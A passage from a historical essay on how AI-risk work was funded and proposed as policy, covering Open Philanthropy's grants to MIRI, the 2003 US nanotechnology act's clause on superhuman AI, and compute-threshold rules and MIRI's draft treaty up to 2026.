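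One reason to treat the verdict with caution is that all four technical advisers, Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and Olah, had co-written "Concrete Problems", so they already had views about which research mattered most. Christiano, who had also worked with MIRI, was the most optimistic of the four. The outside academics were mostly unimpressed too, although one admired a paper on getting a program to reason about programs like itself. MIRI had predicted this reaction and said that reviewers would need much longer discussions to appreciate the work. If MIRI was right, the agenda was specific enough for outsiders to contribute to, but they still found its importance hard to judge.

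Open Philanthropy declined to make the larger grant and gave MIRI $500,000 instead. It wanted to support MIRI's unusual approach in case its own assessment was wrong, to increase the number of people working on safety, and to recognise that MIRI had described the problem in depth when few others did. It also called MIRI "shovel-ready", because MIRI worked only on safety and could use more money. Soares had explained that a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for 9 core researchers and 4 to 8 supporting ones. MIRI now had the fundable proposal it had lacked in 2011, and it received a substantial grant despite the funder's strong reservations about the research.

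MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant so far. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* reported a renewal of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was that a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction" very positively. This method addressed the problem of the box by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research as a whole because of its other advisers' opinions. The renewal therefore depended on an expert's endorsement of a specific result that the expert could assess.

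### Spending before and after

Farquhar estimated spending by organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. The table gives his figures, in millions of dollars, from the version of the article published by CEA.

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
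| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

The figures for companies are especially rough. Farquhar estimated how much time their researchers spent on safety and assumed that a full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. He also assumed that FLI's grant winners spent nothing in 2015 and 37 per cent of their grants in 2016. He left out possibly relevant mainstream research on topics such as verification.

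MIRI was the only non-profit doing technical research, so the table shows its growth. Its spending rose from about $500,000 a year in early 2011 to around $950,000 by 2014, then by about 70 per cent in a single year. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI's income in 2015 was $1.6 million.

MIRI grew steadily while it was estimating the cost of projects and holding its first workshops, and much faster in the year after it published the agenda. The timing fits the view that a lack of concrete proposals had held back support, but FLI's conference and the success of Bostrom's book came in almost the same months. The new funding at companies is harder to attribute to MIRI, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their own researchers and worked mostly on machine learning.

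### The book, deep learning and famous supporters

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, about five months before MIRI's agenda appeared. He argued at length that an AI far more capable than people might be impossible to control unless its designers solved that problem first. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May, the physicist Stephen Hawking had signed a newspaper article with Russell and two other scientists, in which they criticised how little serious research people were doing on the risk. Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he was concerned too.

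Most of these endorsements appeared before MIRI's agenda existed, and none was a response to it. *Superintelligence* described many possible strategies, but it was not a fundable proposal. It contained no budget, and its chapters did not end with research questions. Peter (2016) recalled in *The AI Safety Landscape*, a December post on an investor's blog, that Yudkowsky had complained two and a half years earlier that almost nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risk from AI. Peter now found a talk from MIRI hard to distinguish from one by a speaker with mainstream connections. He thought the book had catalysed much of the change, although it had affected the people he knew less than he had hoped.

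Progress in deep learning began earlier. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company trying to build general AI, for several hundred million dollars. Selman thought advances like these had changed his colleagues' minds. These advances are also why wealthy companies employed people who could work on safety. But after two years of rapid progress, funders were still spending very little on safety work in 2014, and MIRI and Bostrom's institute did almost all of it, so the advances alone evidently did not persuade funders, at least not quickly.

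*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes in detail what persuaded Karnofsky. He had taken experts' silence to mean that they had good arguments against the Institute. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and learned that most of their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risk but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014 his organisation began its own small investigation.

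Karnofsky described the reception of *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic influence on his views. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted praise, Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. He also noticed that no AI researcher used his own argument about tools and agents. Reports from Puerto Rico then convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

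In 2012 he had expected powerful AI to be a tool whose workings people could inspect. Deep learning and reinforcement learning made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that their inner workings might be very hard to understand. He also credited MIRI with improving its operations, particularly its focus, but did not list its technical agenda among his reasons.

This is the best single piece of evidence against the missing-proposal view, because Karnofsky had asked for clearer plans and measures for years and later controlled a great deal of money. However, he was recalling his own reasoning, and he was explaining why he accepted the cause, not why he approved particular grants. MIRI's focus also improved partly because it turned to technical research. In the shorter *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky said he had become less insistent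 on projects that give quick feedback, so he had partly relaxed the demand that a detailed plan with early results would have met.

After Karnofsky accepted the cause, the shortage of proposals became a practical problem. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority but was not sure it would find very large funding opportunities that year. It soon found one in Russell's centre at Berkeley, which it awarded about $5.5 million over five years, more than ten times its first grant to MIRI. Russell was a leading figure in mainstream AI research and had a definite research direction, building machines that learn what people want. MIRI had worked on a similar question for much longer, but Open Philanthropy gave more to Russell, whose colleagues would listen to him.

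### Who joined, and who had nothing to join

Money and researchers sometimes went to different agendas. FLI's broad priorities attracted the most applicants, mainly academics who could adapt their existing work to the new grants. MIRI's agenda attracted fewer people, but MIRI employed them full-time. It had 3 full-time researchers when it drafted the agenda and 7 research fellows at the end of 2016. "Concrete Problems" suited people who were already employed by AI companies. AI Impacts reported that several important researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of 3 or 4 full-time safety researchers by the end of 2016, most of whom had joined recently.

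The numbers were still very small, which is consistent with an early stage of building acceptance for an idea, but the agendas gave specialists something to criticise. For instance, Open Philanthropy's advisers criticised MIRI's choice of problems, and in 2016 MIRI began a second agenda on systems developed from current machine learning.

Work on strategy and policy grew much less than technical work. Technical spending rose almost fivefold between 2014 and 2016, while spending on strategy nearly doubled. Farquhar thought this was probably because people found it harder to specify how someone should enter non-technical work. Most of Bostrom's book was about strategy, so his fame should have helped strategy at least as much as mathematics. The difference in growth is therefore some of the better evidence that a defined set of problems helps a field grow, although part of it is due to companies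 having commercial reasons to hire technical researchers.

On the discussion page for the CEA version of Farquhar's article, a reader asked whether anyone had written an equivalent of "Concrete Problems" for strategy. The reader explained that newcomers would want to know what such research was, what skills it required and which specific problems they could work on. Farquhar was not sure anything had been written for that purpose. He had listed guidance for policymakers among the gaps that might open up, and had observed that many people from outside the AI safety community were moving into near-term AI policy but had so far produced relatively little.

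## Whether policy proposals would have been taken up

Policymakers had little guidance on advanced AI in 2017 and almost none in 2003. Yet in December 2003 the United States enacted a law that directed federal agencies to consider AI "which exceeds human capacity". The Singularity Institute had not campaigned for the law, and it had very little effect. Still, the law's history is the best evidence on whether Congress would have accepted a proposal about AI before 2013 if somebody had written one.

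### Sherman's question

On 9 April 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing on a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The committee's briefing paper mentioned Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a novel about predatory swarms of tiny robots, and Bill Joy's *Wired* article, which gave a warning but no plan. The paper noted that many experts dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but it credited him with starting a debate.

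*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), a House Committee on Science transcript, is mostly about tiny particles entering the body and whether social scientists should advise engineers. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, used his five minutes to talk about intelligence, which he called "the most explosive thing in the universe". He pointed out that less than a decade passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need for a system to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

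Sherman asked the four witnesses how many years it would take some branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Ray Kurzweil said 26, and Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said 45. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, said 25 to 30 and was surprised that anyone had asked. Langdon Winner, a political scientist, hoped it would never happen and thought the public would be distressed to learn that researchers were heading towards a successor species.

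Three weeks later the committee amended the bill and approved it. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reports that members accepted Sherman's amendment, which made clear that federal research on the social and ethical effects of nanotechnology should include the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence". COSSA's *Volume 22 Issue 9* (2003), a newsletter for social scientists, reports that the committee rejected another amendment by Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas, which would have reserved 5 per cent of the research money for studying these effects. That would have been $118 million of the bill's three-year budget of $2.36 billion.

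The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19. According to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Presidents Signs Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), the Senate approved its version unanimously in November, and President Bush signed the law on 3 December. The law authorised about $3.7 billion over four years.

The final text of the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) changed Sherman's phrase to "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The act required agencies to ensure that this and other concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology", partly by setting up a research programme on them. It also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies for its responsible development. The last of the six subjects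 Congress listed for that study was the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

### Which requests succeeded

Three of the witnesses had asked the committee for something specific, so the bill shows what kind of proposal could get through.

Winner wanted small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, to hear from experts and write advice. He pointed out that the National Science Foundation (NSF) was already funding such experiments and suggested adding the panels to the bill. A month after the hearing, he said in NetFuture, an online newsletter he wrote for, that the House had added them, "much to everybody's surprise". The act Bush signed still included the panels, and in 2004 Winner called them something of a first in American lawmaking on his blog, Technopolis.

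Peterson asked for a group of unbiased physicists to judge whether molecular manufacturing, building large objects atom by atom, was feasible. Congress ordered a study, but the final act made it about "molecular self-assembly", a much more limited technique. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology complained in Nanotechnology Now that the names were similar enough to fool people. The head of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, defended the change and dismissed the original subject as "futuristic sci-fi notions".

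Colvin supported the 5 per cent reserve, but the committee rejected it. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reports that the Human Genome Project had set aside the same share, so the government had already tried such a rule. On the House floor, Bell also lost two amendments that would have required research on toxicology and energy, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

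Congress was therefore willing to add a low-cost instruction to a popular bill, especially one based on something an agency already did. It was much less willing to dictate how the research budget was spent, and nobody proposed restricting the technology. Kurzweil, who had done much to make superhuman AI a public subject, told the committee that he wanted open debate and shared members' concern about undue regulation. A request to study how people could keep control of a very capable AI would have resembled the proposals that succeeded, but the bill contained nothing like a licence for fast computers.

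### What the agencies did with the clause

The National Research Council's study was due by June 2005. It appeared in 2006 as part of the review *A Matter of Size*, whose advice on responsible development mainly concerned the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment. In 2005 the NSF set up centres for the study of nanotechnology in society at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. In 2008 the Arizona centre organised a forum in which 74 citizens at six sites discussed using new technologies to enhance human abilities.

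The agencies took some action on Winner's panels and on enhancing human intelligence, which the act mentioned in the same clause as superhuman AI. But the act does not appear to have led to any federal programme on controlling superhuman AI.

One reason is that the act covered AI only as a possible product of nanotechnology. An official who wanted to fund AI work could still have argued that it qualified, because the government's definition of nanotechnology covered structures up to about 100 nanometres, and by 2004 Intel was selling processors made with a 90-nanometre process.

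Officials also needed applicants. According to the committee's briefing paper, the NSF invited research on the social effects of nanotechnology in 2001, but received few proposals and funded none. A National Academy of Sciences panel blamed the NSF for making social scientists compete with physicists and engineers, and for including no social scientists on the review committees. Someone applying to study Friendly AI would have had the same trouble, and even fewer people were qualified to review the proposal.

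### The Institute and the congressman

Yudkowsky had an unusually good opportunity to meet Sherman. The preliminary programme in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003) lists both men as speakers in Palo Alto on Sunday 4 May, three days after the committee accepted Sherman's amendment and three days before the House vote. Yudkowsky was due to speak at 9.45 am about a major risk from the sudden jump in computing power he expected nanotechnology to bring, and to outline a way to avoid it. Sherman was due to give his recommendations at 2.15 pm. The organisers introduced him as possibly the first lawmaker to take AI and molecular manufacturing seriously.

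The meeting was off the record, so it is not known whether the two men talked. If they did, it had no public result. Later that month, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard on the SL4 mailing list to name one enforceable regulation.

Hibbard thought SL4's discussion of the hearing showed how people working towards superhuman AI might resist regulation as interference with their research. He was not neutral, since he was arguing with these people, but Yudkowsky's remarks about Congress and Samantha Atkins's about the public support his view. A similar reaction had appeared the previous summer on the Extropians list, another forum for enthusiasts of advanced technology. A contributor signing as "samantha", probably Atkins, discussed an NSF report on converging technologies and found it ominous that the government was starting to believe "these things to be real possibilities".

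This was a strange fear for people who wanted others to take the danger seriously, though it makes sense if they expected official interest to lead to bad rules. But the bill only gave an instruction to study AI and contained no rules about it.

Six months after Bush signed the act, the Institute sent out its first bulletin in *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). The Institute had just appointed an advocacy director to attend conferences, approach communities and individuals, and write for a wider audience. Its main campaign was a website, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*, explaining why Asimov's three laws would not make AI moral. The bulletin does not mention Congress or the act. Hibbard noticed a similar omission two years later, complaining in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that the first Summit had no speaker in favour of regulation.

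Sherman kept returning to the subject without help from the Institute. *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), a speech he updated in 2013, called the creation of intelligence beyond the human level a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build computers that were useful but not self-aware, or at least not "ambitious", meaning that they had a survival instinct and a desire to act on it. He wanted philosophers, scientists and theologians to work on the problem immediately but proposed no law. In 2019 he was still giving Congress much the same statement.

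Yudkowsky could have improved on the advice to DARPA by using his 2001 example of an AI with three goals, which suggested that a machine can resist its programmers without a survival instinct. An official who had already asked an agency to change how it designed computers might well have wanted to hear that.

In Kingdon's terms there was a policy window in 2003, but only for small proposals. A popular bill was moving quickly, a committee member was interested, and colleagues accepted his wording. Someone with a page of text could have asked for a study of AI control by people who understood computing, or for a small grant programme like the one McGinnis suggested in 2010. The money needed was trivial by federal standards. One-thousandth of what the act authorised for the NSF in 2005 was $385,000, while in May 2004 the Institute was looking for donors to match $10,000 towards Yudkowsky's salary.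 The authorised money might not have been spent, and the NSF might have chosen nanoscientists to review the applications, but the Institute would have lost very little by asking.

The same opportunity would not have helped Hibbard. He posted his draft three weeks after the House vote, but before the Senate vote, and he thought regulation would be premature until machines showed real intelligence. Congress was unwilling to reserve 5 per cent of a research budget, so it would not have given the government a monopoly on powerful computers.

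### When people dislike the remedy

A concrete proposal might also have done harm. If AI researchers had come to associate the danger with licences and inspectors, they might have become less willing to believe in it. Two psychologists at Duke University found this effect, which they called solution aversion, in other political disputes.

Campbell and Kay (2014) reported four studies in *Solution Aversion*. Three were about environmental problems, mainly why Republicans doubted them more than Democrats did, and the fourth was about crime. Their university's news service, Duke Today (2014), described three experiments with 120 to 188 participants each.

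In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the 21st century. Some then read about addressing this through government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about a free-market approach, such as innovation in green technology. Among Republicans who had read about regulation, 22 per cent afterwards expected a rise at least as large as the statement predicted, compared with 55 per cent of those who had read about the free-market approach. The proposed solution made no difference to Democrats' expectations.

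The crime study found a similar effect among supporters of gun control, who were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

A gap of 33 percentage points is large, but the groups were small. Dividing 120 people by party and by the solution they read about leaves about 30 in each group. The experiments also measured what people said just after reading a short text, so they do not show how long the doubt lasts. Most participants were not experts on the questions they were judging, whereas AI researchers had technical reasons for thinking that superhuman AI was far away.

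On the other hand, regulation would have threatened those researchers' work as well as their politics, which might make the effect stronger. Yudkowsky expected the whole AI community to fight a restriction on supercomputers. The stronger effect is still a guess, because no experiment has tested whether reading about licences makes AI researchers less worried about AI.

The historical evidence for solution aversion is mixed. Members of SL4 hated the idea of regulation but kept believing that AI might kill everyone. That is compatible with solution aversion, since they had another remedy they liked very much, Friendly AI research. The AAAI panel was sceptical of the danger in 2009 after Horvitz had invited it to consider policies for constraining AI, but slow progress in the field explains its scepticism at least as well as solution aversion does. In 2015 many researchers signed the Future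 of Life Institute's letter, which asked only for research. Solution aversion would predict this too, but by then the signatories had also seen several years of rapid progress.

If solution aversion does apply to AI risk, it gives the Institute a better defence than Yudkowsky's argument that legislators would choose the wrong rule. Leading with research would have kept the people who had to do that research open-minded. But solution aversion is a reason to be careful about which proposals to show to whom, and it would not have been a reason to avoid asking Sherman for a study.

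### A speed limit from 2003 and the thresholds after 2023

Governments eventually regulated AI according to computing power, as Hibbard had suggested. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act use the same 10^26 threshold.

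Hibbard's limit of 10^15 was a speed, in operations per second, while these are totals for a whole training run. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need 10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the American threshold.

| Rule | Training threshold (operations) | Time needed at 10^15 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 | about 3,200 years |
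| EU AI Act | 10^25 | about 320 years |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025), ban | 10^24 | about 32 years |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025), monitoring | 10^22 | about 4 months |

Biden's order also had a threshold for speed, which is easier to compare with Hibbard's limit. It required companies to report computer clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, 100,000 times that limit.

A single chip can now exceed that limit. Nvidia's B200, which data centres were using in large numbers by 2026, performs slightly more than 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. At the 64-bit precision common in scientific computing, it performs about 4 × 10^13, roughly the speed of the Japanese supercomputer in Hibbard's example. Hibbard's draft did not specify a precision, so a developer and an inspector could have disagreed about whether one chip needed a licence.

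Hibbard's limit on ordinary chips would have become a problem even sooner. He wanted to restrict open sales of chips faster than 10^12 operations per second, or perhaps 10^11. He thought 10^12 would be plenty for ordinary users and was about where the technology behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, would reach its limit. Under the strict version of the draft, shops could not have sold Sony's PlayStation 5, which came out in 2020 and runs at about 10^13 operations per second.

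Hibbard's numbers failed because he underestimated how much chips would improve and tied his limit to guesses about the computing power needed for human-level intelligence. An unrevised law would have come to regulate games consoles and small research projects, and it would probably have lost public support long before anyone built a dangerous AI. This is a reason to wait before choosing a number, but a weaker reason to avoid drafting a law early, because the rest of his proposal has held up better. Later legislators also used computing power to decide which developers to regulate, though they seem to have arrived at the idea independently.

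Policymakers also expected their compute thresholds to become outdated. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, and California requires a state agency to recommend updates every year. These provisions were needed. When Biden signed his order, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, but by outside estimates xAI's Grok 3 passed that total about 16 months later. Hibbard could have included a similar procedure in 2003 without knowing how chips would develop.

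### MIRI turns to governments

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should stop all large AI training runs indefinitely and worldwide. He wanted them to track every advanced AI chip sold and to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. In 2001, he had thought that people should not attempt a global ban because it was so unlikely to work.

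MIRI changed its priorities that year and explained the change in a January 2024 strategy update. It put policy first, public communication second and technical research third. MIRI gave two main reasons. It thought research on making AI safe had gone much too slowly to succeed before somebody built superhuman AI. It had also found the public and officials more willing to listen than it expected after ChatGPT and several public warnings by well-known researchers.

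In giving the first reason, MIRI abandoned the central bet of *Creating Friendly AI*, that a small group could solve the technical problem in time. The second reason was a policy window. MIRI had become more pessimistic about research and more hopeful about politics, and either change would have made a ban look better than before. But Yudkowsky himself said in 2008 that a political movement takes decades to build, and MIRI was starting one when it believed very little time was left.

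MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities open to inspection. The treaty would also restrict research that could make powerful AI possible with less computing power.

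The sixteen H100s in MIRI's proposal perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision, only 16 times Hibbard's limit. Both proposals also rely on the small number of chip factories and provide for international inspection. But Hibbard wanted to license safe projects, whereas MIRI did not think anyone yet knew how to build a superhuman AI safely. Yudkowsky's colleagues produced the kind of enforceable detail he had demanded from Hibbard, but only 22 years after he demanded it.

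The draft treaty is a ready solution in Kingdon's sense, since it specifies the parties, thresholds and inspections. No government appears to have adopted or formally proposed it by early December 2026. It would also be much more disruptive than any earlier proposal, because it bans even new training runs far smaller than those leading companies were already carrying out in 2023, and so would stop their main line of work.

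### How far the milder proposals got

California shows how a proposal can change on its way into law. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, build in a way to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, then introduced SB 53, which dropped the shutdown and audit requirements, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. This softening up happened quickly, and it depended on having a first draft that people could object to.

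California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' article "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither state requires developers to get permission before training a model, which Hibbard's licences would have required.

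In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request was closer to a research programme than to a ban. Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and in November outlined legislation that included government power to block risky training. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be shaping the rules for their own benefit. The plan had not become law by early December.

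These employees are also evidence against a simple version of solution aversion, because they asked for regulation even though it threatens their work more directly than almost anyone else's. But they are a self-selected group, and many had joined their companies because they were already worried about AI.

Events after 2022 suggest that the lack of an earlier draft barely delayed mild rules. Biden's staff produced a reporting requirement with a numerical threshold within 11 months of ChatGPT's release. They could draw on several years of AI policy research, but not on a bill from the Institute. If officials could produce a workable rule that quickly once they wanted one, a better version of Hibbard's draft would have saved them months at most.

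The delay may have mattered more for strong rules. MIRI had no treaty text in the spring of 2023, when public alarm was new and governments were preparing their first international summit on AI safety, and did not publish one until two and a half years later. But governments did not take up the treaty then either, so the lack of a text in 2023 was probably not the main obstacle.

This is limited evidence about the years before 2013, because conditions were so different. Officials in 2023 could try the technology themselves, had a handful of rich companies to regulate, and were hearing from famous researchers that the danger was real. In 2003 Sherman had four witnesses who disagreed about whether superhuman AI was 25 or 45 years away, and no company was close to building it. A law passed in 2025 is weak evidence of what Congress would have done without the later conditions, and a treaty that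 stalled in 2026 might have stalled for different reasons in 2003. The nanotechnology act is more direct evidence. It suggests that regulation was out of reach, but that Congress would probably have accepted a more specific instruction to study AI if someone had written it in the few weeks between Sherman's question and the House vote.
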